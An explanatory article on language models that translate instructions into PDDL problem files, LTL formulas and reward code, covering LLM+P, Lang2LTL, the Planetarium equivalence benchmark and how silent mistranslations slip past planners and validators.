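# Language models that translate instructions into formal goals, planning domains and reward code

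## Formal goals and what a translating model does

Some software agents use two programs to follow an instruction. The first, the translator, is a language model that turns a request in ordinary words into a formal objective, such as a goal for a planner, a formula in temporal logic, or code that scores behaviour. The second, the solver, looks for behaviour that meets this objective exactly as written. The solver may be a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions; a controller-synthesis tool, which builds rules of behaviour from a logical specification; or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error. Researchers have built such pipelines for home robots, for robots that navigate by a map, and for testing video games automatically.

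Solvers need an exact objective. A planner has to decide whether the goal holds in each of thousands of possible situations, and a learning algorithm needs a number after every step of every practice run. The words "tidy up the kitchen" provide neither a test nor a number. Few users can write an exact objective themselves. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) notes that writing specifications for a planner takes substantial expertise. Even when experts are available, the work adds up. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) gives the example of game testing. An expert describes the rules of a game once, and software can read the starting situation from the game itself, but each of hundreds of tests needs its own goal, and most of the people who think up the tests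 don't know the planning language.

Before language models, specialists wrote such goals by hand, or researchers trained a semantic parser, a program that maps sentences to formulas, for one domain. These parsers worked poorly in other domains. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two of them. One, made for a synthetic indoor setting called CleanUp World, correctly translated 95.5% of the commands from that setting, though those commands use only six formula structures. The other, made for commands about outdoor landmarks, correctly translated about 46% of those commands and 2.6% of the CleanUp World commands. A general language model needs much less preparation. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote problem files for a classical planner with a single worked example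 from the domain in its prompt and no retraining.

### One instruction in three languages

The robot in the LLM+P work had to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can from the side table. Suppose the owner also requires the robot to stay out of the bedroom.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for planning tasks. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it for a planning competition in 1998, and their manual, *PDDL*, gives its purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain: which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do. A state is a collection of facts, and a fact applies a predicate to objects, as in `(at soup-can side-table)`. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts that it makes true or false. An action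 for picking things up might look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?thing ?place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?place) (at ?thing ?place) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?thing)
               (not (at ?thing ?place)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

Predicates and actions go into the domain file, which serves for every task in that household. A separate problem file describes the task of the moment: the objects, the initial state (the robot is at the coffee table, its hand is empty, the can is on the side table) and the goal. For the bottle and the can, GPT-4 wrote this goal:

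```
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle pantry) (at soup-can recycle-bin)))
```

A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$. The preconditions of $a_1$ must hold in the initial state, those of $a_2$ in the state that $a_1$ produces, and so on. All the goal conditions must hold in the state after $a_N$.

The goal constrains only the last state, so it cannot rule out passing through the bedroom on the way. Version 3.0 of PDDL, from 2006, added constraints on the whole path. In the basic language, whoever writes the domain file has to anticipate the request, for instance by defining a predicate `(visited ?room)` that the move action makes true. The goal can then include `(not (visited bedroom))`. If the domain file has no such predicate, a translator that writes only problem files cannot express the owner's instruction in the goal, even if it interprets the instruction correctly.

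Linear temporal logic, LTL for short, suits the bedroom condition better, because its formulas state conditions on whole sequences of states. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. It starts from propositions, which are true or false in each state, such as `in_bedroom`, combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds operators for time:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
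- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The owner's instruction becomes

```
F (bottle_in_pantry ∧ can_in_bin) ∧ G ¬in_bedroom
```

Writing the first part without brackets, as `F bottle_in_pantry ∧ F can_in_bin`, changes its meaning because the two conditions no longer have to be true at the same time. A robot satisfies that version if it puts the bottle in the pantry, takes it out again, leaves it on the floor and then throws the can away. Specifying an order requires the "until" operator, `U`. If the owner wants the can gone before the robot picks up the mustard bottle, the formula needs the extra condition `¬holding_bottle U can_in_bin`. The Lang2LTL system of Liu and colleagues uses the same construction, writing "go to A, but only after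 visiting B" as `F A ∧ (¬A U B)`.

To act on a formula, a solver can convert it into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the task is done and what is still outstanding or forbidden. The solver then plans over pairs of world states and automaton states. This lets it handle conditions such as "only after the bank", because the automaton tracks whether the robot has already been to the bank, which the robot's current position alone would not show.

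Reward code works differently from both. In reinforcement learning the solver looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. It judges a policy by a reward function, which returns a number $r_t$ for each step $t$, and tries to make the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

as large as possible. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Somebody has to write the function, or a language model does, as in Eureka, a system in which the model writes reward code and revises it after training runs. For the household task it could be as short as this:

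```python
def reward(state):
    r = 0.0
    if (state.at("mustard-bottle", "pantry")
            and state.at("soup-can", "recycle-bin")):
        r += 1.0        # task complete, the run ends here
    if state.robot_in("bedroom"):
        r -= 0.05
    return r
```

In this version the owner's prohibition has become a penalty that a large enough time saving can outweigh. For example, with γ = 0.99, the robot might finish at step 20 by cutting through the bedroom, where it spends steps 10 and 11, or at step 40 by going round. Going round earns 0.99⁴⁰, about 0.67. The short cut earns 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, minus about 0.09 in penalties, or 0.73, so the best policy under this code goes through the bedroom. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the short cut earns only 0.64 and the robot goes round. The threshold is about 0.083, but it depends on the floor plan and on γ, and the owner's sentence specifies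 neither. An LTL formula needs no such number, but reward code can express preferences that come in degrees, such as "stay out of the bedroom unless it saves a lot of time".

### The pipeline and the objective slot

Whatever the target language, the parts stand in the same order:

```
                           objective slot
                                 |
                                 v
instruction --> translator --> [formal objective] --> solver --> actions


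^


|


model of the world
                                 (domain file, map or simulator)
```

The objective slot is the part of the pipeline that holds the solver's goal. Experts used to fill it, but in these systems the translator does. The solver never receives the owner's words, so anything the translator dropped or changed stays that way unless a later check compares the objective with the instruction.

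Pipelines differ in how much the model has to write. Balyo and colleagues give the model the domain file and a list of the objects, and ask only for the goal clause. Rosa and colleagues ask for a complete problem file, so their model also has to state where everything is at the start, and it can make mistakes there as well as in the goal. In the classical planning problems for which they could check meaning automatically, the initial state alone contains 6 to 57 facts, and a false one changes the task just as a false goal would.

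Words also need grounding, which means linking them to the symbols, places or sensor readings that the solver uses. Lang2LTL does this in a separate step. For example, it extracts the phrase "the store on Main Street", finds the closest entry in a database of landmarks, `walmart`, and puts that symbol into the formula. If the map has two branches of the same coffee chain with the same description, the system chooses one at random, so a formula with the right logical form may still send the robot to the wrong branch.

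### What a sound solver guarantees

This arrangement is appealing partly because many solvers have proven guarantees. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. The LLM+P paper by Liu and colleagues notes that most classical planners are both. Many can also find an optimal plan, such as the shortest one, if they have enough time.

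"Correct" has a narrow meaning in that sentence. Let $M$ be the stated model of the world, $s_0$ the stated initial state and $G$ the stated goal. Soundness means that if the planner returns a plan, carrying it out from $s_0$, in a world that behaves as $M$ describes, ends in a state where $G$ holds. The instruction is not part of this definition. The owner gets what she asked for only if $G$ also means what she meant and $s_0$ and $M$ match her actual flat, and a better planner does not help with either condition.

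The same limit applies to checks on the planner's output. VAL, a standard program for validating plans, checks action by action whether a plan works. Rosa and colleagues use it and state that it validates plans for the problem that the language model generated. Passing VAL is good evidence that the planner worked but almost no evidence that the translation was right, since a plan for the wrong problem can pass just as easily.

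Solvers for LTL offer the same kind of conditional guarantee. When Liu and colleagues connected Lang2LTL to a four-legged robot in two indoor environments, some commands were impossible to satisfy, and the planner's guarantees ensured that the robot stopped instead of attempting them. The failures came from wrong translations, as one would expect if the solver's guarantees hold. Reinforcement learning generally offers weaker guarantees. An algorithm that trains a neural network on reward code usually comes with no proof that the resulting policy is the best one under that code, so a user who sees odd behaviour has to work out whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short.

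### Errors that stop the pipeline and errors that pass through it

A formal objective is syntactically correct if it is well formed in the target language, and semantically correct if it means the same thing as the instruction. Software can check syntax in a fraction of a second. Checking meaning is harder, but only that check would catch the errors that matter most for trust.

Many translation errors stop the pipeline by themselves. Liu and colleagues show an early example from GPT-4, which had to describe a puzzle with five stacked blocks without an example to follow. The model used an invented predicate, `empty`, where the planner's domain file has `arm-empty`, and it left out the fact that block b1 stands on the table. The invented predicate alone makes the file unusable, and if somebody corrects it, the missing fact still blocks the task. The goal requires the robot to move b1, but the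 robot can lift a block only from the table or from another block, and the file does not place b1 on either. No plan exists, and a complete planner will determine this. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists such errors, including undeclared objects, inconsistent predicates and incomplete initial facts, and treats the planner as a reliable way to detect those that make a file invalid or unsolvable. These failures waste time, but the robot doesn't move. Failure to find a plan does not always indicate a translation mistake, because a correct translation of an impossible request also has no plan.

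Now let the translator mix up the two destinations in the household task:

```
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle recycle-bin) (at soup-can pantry)))
```

Every object and predicate in this goal exists, and VAL accepts a plan for it, but a robot following that plan throws away the mustard and puts an empty can in the pantry. This is a silent mistranslation, a formal objective that passes every automatic check but describes a different task from the instruction. The error is easy to see in the swapped goal above, but others can be harder to spot. Rosa and colleagues list errors that can remain in a file that parses and has a solution: a wrong initial state, a missing predicate, a subtly incorrect goal, or the wrong quantity for the planner to minimise.

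*Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL, found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions were valid and seemed correct, but only 24.8% were correct. On samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, Rosa and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 produced the right meaning in 93% of cases without a worked example and 98% with one, and that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% both ways, after at most two rounds of automatic repair. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so the size of the improvement is rough, but on these simple domains most of the gap between seeming correct and being correct has closed.

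Informal requests leave more open to interpretation. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL, and gave them to six models from 2025. The models answered between 92% and 96% correctly, and only one of the 540 answers contained invalid syntax. Half of the goals asked for something that the domain file could not express, and the correct answer was to say so. In 18 of those 270 cases, about 7%, a model wrote a PDDL goal anyway. Earlier versions of the prompt had produced many more such answers, and the researchers reduced the number by explaining in the prompt why a goal might be inexpressible. A PDDL goal written in such a case can still be well formed, and if it is achievable, the planner will achieve it.

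Each of these percentages comes from a program or an expert comparing the model's output with a reference, which is a formal version that people have written or approved. For formal languages, output usually counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference, even if it is worded differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, calls checking a specification circular, because it requires an oracle that is itself a correct formalisation. Benchmark builders can avoid this by preparing the references in advance. The owner of the mustard bottle can't, because she wouldn't need the translator if she already had a correct problem file to compare with.

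## LLM+P: problem files for a classical planner

LLM+P divides the work between a person, a language model and a planner. Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 with GPT-4 as the translator and Fast Downward, an open-source classical planner, as the solver. A run has four steps:

1. A person writes the domain file, once for each domain, and one worked example, which is a short task in English together with its problem file.
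2. GPT-4 receives the worked example, the description of a new task and a request for the matching problem file, and writes that file.
3. Fast Downward reads the new problem file together with the domain file and searches for a plan.
4. GPT-4 puts the plan into English, or the system passes it to the robot's controls.

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot knows from its conversation with the user when to start the pipeline, and that somebody has supplied both the worked example and a domain file that defines what the robot can do. The first assumption is a real restriction, since they did not ask GPT-4 to recognise planning requests and left that to future work. Since the supplied domain file defines the actions, GPT-4 can make mistakes only in the objects, the initial state, the goal and the quantity that the planner should minimise.

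### The five-block example

The paper's main example starts with five blocks in one stack, from top to bottom b5, b3, b4, b2, b1. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1, and no block may have more than one block directly on top of it. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it gave six moves. The first three work, putting b5 on the table, b3 on b5 and b4 on the table. The fourth fails because it puts b2 on b5, which already has b3 on it. The classical planner's solution is the same except that its fourth move puts b2 on the table.

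Without a worked example, GPT-4 also got the problem file wrong. The goal was right, but the file used an invented predicate, left out a fact about b1, and declared the blocks incorrectly.

| What GPT-4 wrote | What the domain file needs | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| `(empty)` | `(arm-empty)` | A parser finds no such predicate |
| Blocks declared with the type `block` | Blocks without that type | A parser finds no such type |
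| Nothing about what b1 stands on | `(on-table b1)` | The planner finds that no plan exists |

The type error arises because the domain file for this puzzle, which planning researchers call Blocksworld, defines no type called `block`. This detail comes from *TIC* (Agarwal and Sreepathy, 2024), which used the same domain files.

Two of the three faults are wrong guesses about names. The prompt printed in the paper contains the task description and the request for a problem file, but not the domain file, so GPT-4 could not know that the predicate was called `arm-empty`. The worked example contains that name, along with `on-table` and a list of untyped blocks. With the example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve.

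### Results on 140 tasks

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues took seven domains from past planning competitions and generated 20 tasks in each. Among these, Barman has a robot mix cocktails, Floortile has robots paint patterns on a floor without stepping on wet tiles, and Grippers has robots carry balls between rooms. Storage involves moving crates with hoists, Termes involves building towers, and Tyreworld involves changing flat tyres. The planner had 200 seconds per task.

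The LLM+P paper compares its method with GPT-4 planning directly and with Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps and rates the partial plans while a program searches among them. The figures are percentages of the 20 tasks.

| Domain | LLM+P, with example | LLM+P, no example | GPT-4 plans, with example | GPT-4 plans, no example | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
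| Barman | 20 (100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 95 (100) | 0 | 35 (50) | 25 (60) | 10 (20) |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 0 | 15 (30) | 20 | 0 (5) |
| Tyreworld | 10 (90) | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Storage | 85 | 0 | 0 (25) | 0 | 0 |
| Termes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in parentheses mean different things in different columns. Where GPT-4 did the planning, the first number covers only optimal plans and the number in parentheses covers all correct plans, including suboptimal ones. For LLM+P, the first number comes from a Fast Downward setting that returns only provably optimal plans. In domains where this setting ran out of time, the number in parentheses gives the result of LAMA, a setting that also accepts suboptimal plans. For Barman, "20 (100)" therefore means that LAMA found a plan for all 20 of GPT-4's files, but the optimal setting finished in time for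 only four.

Across the table's 140 tasks, LLM+P found a correct plan, optimal or not, for 97, GPT-4 with an example for 24 and Tree of Thoughts for 5. With the optimal setting, LLM+P solved 64, less than half, although the paper's abstract claims optimal solutions for most problems. LAMA may have found optimal plans for some of the rest, but it does not guarantee them.

GPT-4's own plans failed mostly because it ignored preconditions. In Barman it reused shot glasses without cleaning them, and in Floortile it had a robot paint a tile the robot was not next to. Tree of Thoughts ranked partial plans reasonably well but often failed to recognise whether a plan had reached the goal, and it usually ran out of time. Without an example, LLM+P scored zero throughout, worse than GPT-4's own planning, probably more because the model had to guess names than because it could not translate.

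Liu and colleagues also ran the pipeline on a real robot, with the mustard bottle and the soup can. The side table and the recycle bin lie on the way from the coffee table to the pantry. LLM+P's plan takes the bottle as far as the side table, puts it down, throws the can away, picks the bottle up again and continues to the pantry, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan delivers the bottle first and comes back for the can, at a cost of 31. Both plans do what the user wanted. LLM+P's plan is optimal for the distances in the problem file, but GPT-4 had to copy those from the description. If it had copied one wrongly, the planner would have optimised the route using the wrong distance.

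### What counted as a success

Liu and colleagues counted the correct plans by hand when GPT-4 did the planning. For LLM+P, they report how often the planner succeeded. Each task comes with a reference problem file, but they do not mention comparing GPT-4's file with it or testing the resulting plan against it, so it is unclear whether a solvable but wrong problem file would have counted as a success.

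Most of the reported failures were visible. GPT-4 had left out part of the initial state, such as the facts that connect the floor tiles, and the planner could not solve the task. If all preconditions and goal conditions require facts to be true, never false, as in Blocksworld, such omissions can leave the user without a plan or with a longer one than necessary, but they cannot make the plan wrong. To see why, let $s$ be the real initial state and $s'$ the state in the file, which lacks some facts but contains no false ones, so that $s' \subseteq s$. Any action that is possible in $s'$ is also possible in $s$, because all the facts it needs are there too. The action adds and removes the same facts in both cases, so the state it produces from $s'$ is again contained in the state it produces from $s$. Repeating this for every step shows that a plan that reaches the goal from $s'$ also reaches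 it from $s$.

Omissions from the goal have the opposite effect, because they make the task easier. If GPT-4 had dropped the condition that b4 should be on b1, the planner would have returned a plan of ten actions instead of twelve and left b4 on the table. A false fact in the initial state is also dangerous, because the planner may rely on it. An evaluation that counts solved files would count either case as a success. An attentive user might notice the dropped condition when GPT-4 describes the plan in English, but the success rates do not cover that step.

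Agarwal and Sreepathy provide a partial check by rerunning LLM+P on the same 140 tasks and comparing each generated file with the reference. For GPT-4, averaged over three runs, the files matched in 40% of the Storage tasks, where the original paper reports an 85% success rate, and in 72% of the Tyreworld tasks, where it reports 90%. Silent mistranslations could account for some of these gaps, but their number is unclear because the runs were separate and the comparison is strict. A file is rejected if its number of initial facts differs from the reference, even if the missing fact has no effect on the plan. In Termes, 53% of the files matched, but only 20% of the tasks were solved in the original experiment. Differences between the runs may have contributed to this, as may the time limit, because a correct file counts as a failure if the planner doesn't finish.

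Agarwal and Sreepathy also had GPT-3.5 rephrase the task descriptions, which follow a fixed pattern in the original set. For example, "ball1 is in room4" became part of a longer sentence about how the balls are distributed. LLM+P's match rate fell from 95% to zero in Grippers and also fell to zero in Storage, Termes and Tyreworld, while it was 100% in Barman and Blocksworld. Agarwal and Sreepathy do not analyse the zeros. The all-or-nothing results suggest one systematic mismatch in each failed domain more than scattered misreadings. Either way, a single worked example did not prepare GPT-4 for ordinary variation in wording in those domains.

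In their own system, TIC, the model translates only what the text contains into short logical rules, and a logic program derives the rest. In Floortile, for instance, a handwritten rule makes a tile clear if no robot stands on it, and others work out which tiles are neighbours. With one example per domain, GPT-4 produced matching files for all 140 original tasks, including the 20 Floortile tasks, none of which LLM+P had matched. Somebody has to write these rules for each domain, however. Newer models need less of this help, at least in simple domains. In the tests by Rosa and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the whole problem file themselves and rarely got it wrong.

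The number of errors a planner exposes also depends on the pipeline. In *NL2Plan* (2024), a system that starts from a short text description, the planner exposed two of five failures by finding no plan, but it did not expose the other three.

### The argument for separating translation from planning

Liu and colleagues divided the work this way because they considered language models bad at planning but good at translation, and they regarded PDDL as one more language to translate into. Evidence at the time strongly supported the claim about planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT models on tasks like those of the planning competitions. Only about 12% of the plans by GPT-4, the best of them, worked. In Blocksworld, with three to five blocks and an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 tasks. After the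 researchers replaced the names of the actions and predicates with random ones, it solved 12. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so they concluded that the models relied on patterns in familiar words.

Making a plan requires knowing which actions exist and what they do, and then choosing and ordering them so that no step undoes what a later one needs. Models trained on the web know a great deal about actions and their effects. But choosing and ordering them requires a search through combinations, which Valmeekam and colleagues thought the models could not do. Classical planners do this search well.

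This explanation supports LLM+P, but it also supports another arrangement, which Valmeekam and colleagues tested. They had the model propose a plan, then gave it either to LPG, a planner that repairs flaws in a candidate plan, or to the validator VAL, whose error messages went back to the model for another attempt. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from a model's plan than from an empty or random one. They called this setting LLM-Modulo, and a 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues made the general case for it. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) summarises that case as saying that models may not plan effectively themselves but can play a significant supporting role.

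LLM+P requires more trust in the language model than the setup tested by Valmeekam and colleagues. In their tests, the benchmark supplied the goal and the model only suggested a plan. A bad suggestion only wasted time, because LPG repaired it or VAL rejected it. In LLM+P, the model writes the goal that the planner uses to judge every plan, so a mistake in the goal changes which plans count as correct.

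The second half of the original claim, that models translate well, had weaker support. Vyas and colleagues tested 20 models from before 2025, giving them the domain file but no worked examples. On about 13,000 task descriptions, the best model wrote a problem file equivalent to the reference in about 32% of cases. In a separate planning test on 160 tasks, the best model found a valid plan for 17%, against 86% for a classical planner. The models were better at translating than at planning, but still translated most tasks incorrectly. The much higher scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have since strengthened this half of the claim.

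### Newer models that plan directly

The first half has become much weaker. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight competition domains. Some were far larger than those of 2023, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the domain and problem files and had to write a plan without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

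| Planner or model | Tasks solved (of 360) | With all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 thus matched LAMA, the planner that LLM+P used when the optimal setting ran out of time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the winners of the 2023 competition. The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

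Random names still hurt the models, though Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. In its reasoning traces, it often recognised a familiar puzzle such as Sokoban from the structure alone, so memory may have helped. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never recognised. The effect was larger in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), which renamed the predicates of Blocksworld step by step and left the tasks otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model never declined to answer, so the additional failures were all plans with malformed or impossible actions. A translator also depends on names, because it has to link "your arm is empty" to a predicate in the domain file, and cryptic names would probably make that harder.

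Classical planners still have advantages over language models, even those with a high solve rate. They are sound, while a model may return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues also note that planners keep a decisive lead when the task calls for the shortest plan, and that they solve some tasks in seconds on a single processor core, while the models need clusters of graphics processors.

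A formal goal is also still needed. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check each plan against a problem file they had generated themselves, so they could discard every invalid plan, but a user who gives the instruction in English has no such file.

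## Planetarium: testing whether a problem file means what the text said

Benchmark builders have a correct problem file because they can write the file first and then describe it in English. *Planetarium*, built by five researchers at Brown University, uses such files as references and checks whether a generated file describes the same problem. A planner cannot check this because it never receives the instruction, so it can find a plan for a file that has nothing to do with the request. A file is easiest to solve when its goal already holds at the start, because a plan with no actions solves it.

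Comparing the text of the two files leads to the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. A correct file may list the goal conditions in a different order, use other names for the blocks, or leave out conditions that follow from the rest. Planetarium therefore needs a definition of when two files pose the same problem.

### When two planning problems are equivalent

For a given problem, let $L$ be the set of all facts that the predicates and objects can form. The problem has a set of possible states $S$, each of them a subset of $L$, a set of actions $A$, an initial state $s_0$ and a set of goal facts $G$. The goal leaves every fact outside $G$ open, so several states may satisfy it:

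$$S_G = \{\, s \in S : G \subseteq s \,\}$$

Two problems with the same rules for how actions change the world are equivalent if a one-to-one matching $f$ between their facts turns one problem into the other. If $f(s)$ is the state that results from replacing every fact in $s$ with its partner, the conditions are

$$f(S^1) = S^2, \qquad f(s_0^1) = s_0^2, \qquad f(S_G^1) = S_G^2, \qquad f(A^1) = A^2$$

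Here $f(S^1)$ means applying $f$ to every state in the set, and $f(A^1)$ means applying it to each action's preconditions and effects. After the replacement, the two problems have the same possible states, start state, goal states and actions.

Both files use the same domain file, so the predicates agree from the outset and only the objects need matching. A matching $\varphi$ between the objects determines the partner of every fact. For a predicate $q$ and objects $o_1, \dots, o_k$,

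$$f(q(o_1, \dots, o_k)) = q(\varphi(o_1), \dots, \varphi(o_k))$$

The condition on goals compares sets of states, so two goals can match even if one lists more facts than the other. This works only if $S$ leaves out impossible states. At one point, the paper's proof lets $S$ contain every combination of facts, including states in which a block is clear and has another block on top of it. Adding a condition to a goal would then always change its set of goal states, even if the condition could never be false. The algorithm avoids this problem by considering only goal states reachable from the initial state.

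### A worked example with three blocks

Suppose block b1 stands on b2, b2 and b3 stand on the table, and the robot's arm is empty. The user asks for a tower with b1 on top, b2 in the middle and b3 at the bottom. A model might write any of these goals:

```
short:  (and (on b1 b2) (on b2 b3))

long:   (and (arm-empty) (on-table b3) (on b2 b3)
             (on b1 b2) (clear b1))

loose:  (and (clear b1) (on b2 b3))
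```

In the loose goal, "b1 on top" has become "nothing is on b1". A planner satisfies this goal in four actions: lift b1 off b2, put it on the table, pick up b2 and put it on b3. The plan ends with b1 on the table, and building the requested tower takes two more actions.

To compare a generated file with the reference, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph with one node for every object and one for every listed fact. Edges run from each fact to the objects in it and record the position of each object, so `(on b1 b2)` and `(on b2 b1)` produce different edges. They also record whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal.
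2. It looks for easy cases. If the files have different numbers of objects, or if their initial states don't match, they are not equivalent. If the complete graphs already match as written, they are.
3. Otherwise it completes both goals by adding every fact that holds in all reachable goal states.
4. It joins each initial state with its completed goal and looks for a one-to-one matching of nodes that preserves all edges and labels.

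Completing the short goal gives the long one. The bottom block b3 has b2 on it, so the arm cannot be holding b3. Since b3 also cannot be on either of the blocks above it, it must be on the table. All three blocks are in the tower, so no block is left to be on b1 or in the arm. The algorithm therefore adds `(on-table b3)`, `(clear b1)` and `(arm-empty)`.

The loose goal allows two final states, one with b1 on the table and one with b1 on b2. In both, b3 is on the table and the arm is empty, so the algorithm adds these facts. It does not add `(on b1 b2)`, which holds in only one.

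| Goal | Facts as written | Facts after completion | Nodes in the joined graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Long | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Loose | 2 | 4 | 13 |

Each joined graph has three nodes for the blocks and six for the facts of the initial state, plus one for each goal fact. The short and long goals produce identical graphs. The loose goal's graph has one node too few, so no matching exists and the algorithm rejects it, although the planner solved the problem.

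Completing the goal is the difficult step. A fact holds in every reachable goal state only if no plan leads to a state where the goal is true and the fact is false. Checking this is itself a planning problem, which would have to be solved for every candidate fact. The researchers avoided it by writing rules for each domain by hand. In Blocksworld, for example, if the goal specifies whether each block is clear, has a block on it, or is held by the arm, then any block without a stated support must be on the table. In Gripper, if the goal assigns every ball to a room, any gripper missing from the goal must be free. With these rules, a comparison takes about 12 milliseconds on a laptop.

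### Requests that leave the choice of blocks open

Some instructions don't specify which object goes where. "Make a tower of height 3" allows any three blocks in any order, but the basic form of PDDL that the benchmark uses requires a goal to name particular blocks. The model's goal and the reference goal can therefore name different blocks or stack them in a different order, even when both follow the instruction.

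For such requests the algorithm has a separate mode, which treats the blocks in the goal as placeholders. It compares the two initial states and the two completed goals separately, so a block can have a different match in each comparison. In the example above, suppose the user had asked only for a single tower and the model had written a goal that puts b3 on b1 and leaves b1 on b2. If the reference has b1 on top, the ordinary mode would reject this goal, because each block's starting position determines which block it matches in the reference. The placeholder mode accepts it, since both goals describe a tower of three.

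The model's choice of order can still affect the length of the plan. Putting b3 on b1 takes two actions, while the tower in the original request takes six. An optimal planner finds the shortest plan for the order the model chose, but a user who had no preference might have wanted the tower that was quicker to build. Other requests refer to particular blocks without naming them, such as a request to swap the bottom blocks of two towers, and the ordinary mode is appropriate for these.

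### Where the definition is too lenient or too strict

Even the ordinary mode ignores object names. This is sensible if a model calls the blocks `x`, `y` and `z`, but it can hide a mistake when the names refer to real objects. Suppose two blocks are on the table and the instruction is "put b1 on b2". If the model writes `(on b2 b1)`, the goal is wrong, but swapping the two names corrects it and leaves the initial state unchanged. The definition therefore counts the files as equivalent, even though a robot following the generated file would put b2 on b1.

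The swapped destinations in the household task show the same weakness. If no initial fact distinguishes the pantry from the recycle bin, exchanging the two makes the wrong goal match the right one. In the LLM+P version, the problem file also contains distances, which would reveal the swap. In *Planetarium*, the issue can arise in tasks that start with all blocks separately on the table, because the blocks are then interchangeable. A model that mixes up the blocks in an explicitly described tower can still pass, so a few wrong answers may count as correct.

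The definition can also reject harmless answers. Suppose the user only wants b2 on b3, and the model adds that the arm must be empty at the end. The reference allows the robot to finish holding b1, so the sets of goal states differ and the file counts as wrong. But every plan for the stricter goal also does what the user asked. As future work, Rosa and colleagues suggest testing whether plans for the generated problem also work for the reference problem, a test that would accept the extra condition.

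### The data

The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs, each with a description and a reference file, covering 73 combinations of starting and final arrangements. Blocksworld tasks include building a staircase of towers and turning every stack upside down. In Gripper, the robot might have to distribute the balls evenly. The benchmark also uses a slightly simplified version of Floortile, with patterns that include a checkerboard.

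| Domain | Pairs | Start and goal both explicit | Start and goal both abstract | Pairs in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 85,605 | 22,595 | 22,706 | 4,993 |
| Gripper | 54,141 | 13,683 | 17,427 | 4,778 |
| Floortile | 6,172 | 2,289 | 2,293 | 6,172 |

An explicit description states each fact, such as "block 1 is on block 2", while an abstract one summarises the arrangement, such as "all blocks are in a single tower". The remaining pairs describe the start explicitly and the goal abstractly, or the reverse. About 80% of the reference files contain more than 40 facts across the initial state and goal.

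All the Floortile pairs are in the test set, so the benchmark's training data contains no examples from that domain. Floortile pairs make up 39% of the test set but only 4% of the whole collection.

### What the models scored in 2024

The models received the description and the domain file. The researchers counted a file as solvable if a plan exists for it, and they wrote specialised planners to check this because general ones were sometimes too slow on the larger problems. A correct file therefore could not be counted as a failure because the planner ran out of time, as it could in LLM+P's results.

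*Planetarium* reports that 96.1% of GPT-4o's files were parseable, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. About 75% of the files were wrong, but only 5.6% failed to parse or had no plan, so the parser and planner together detected roughly one wrong file in thirteen.

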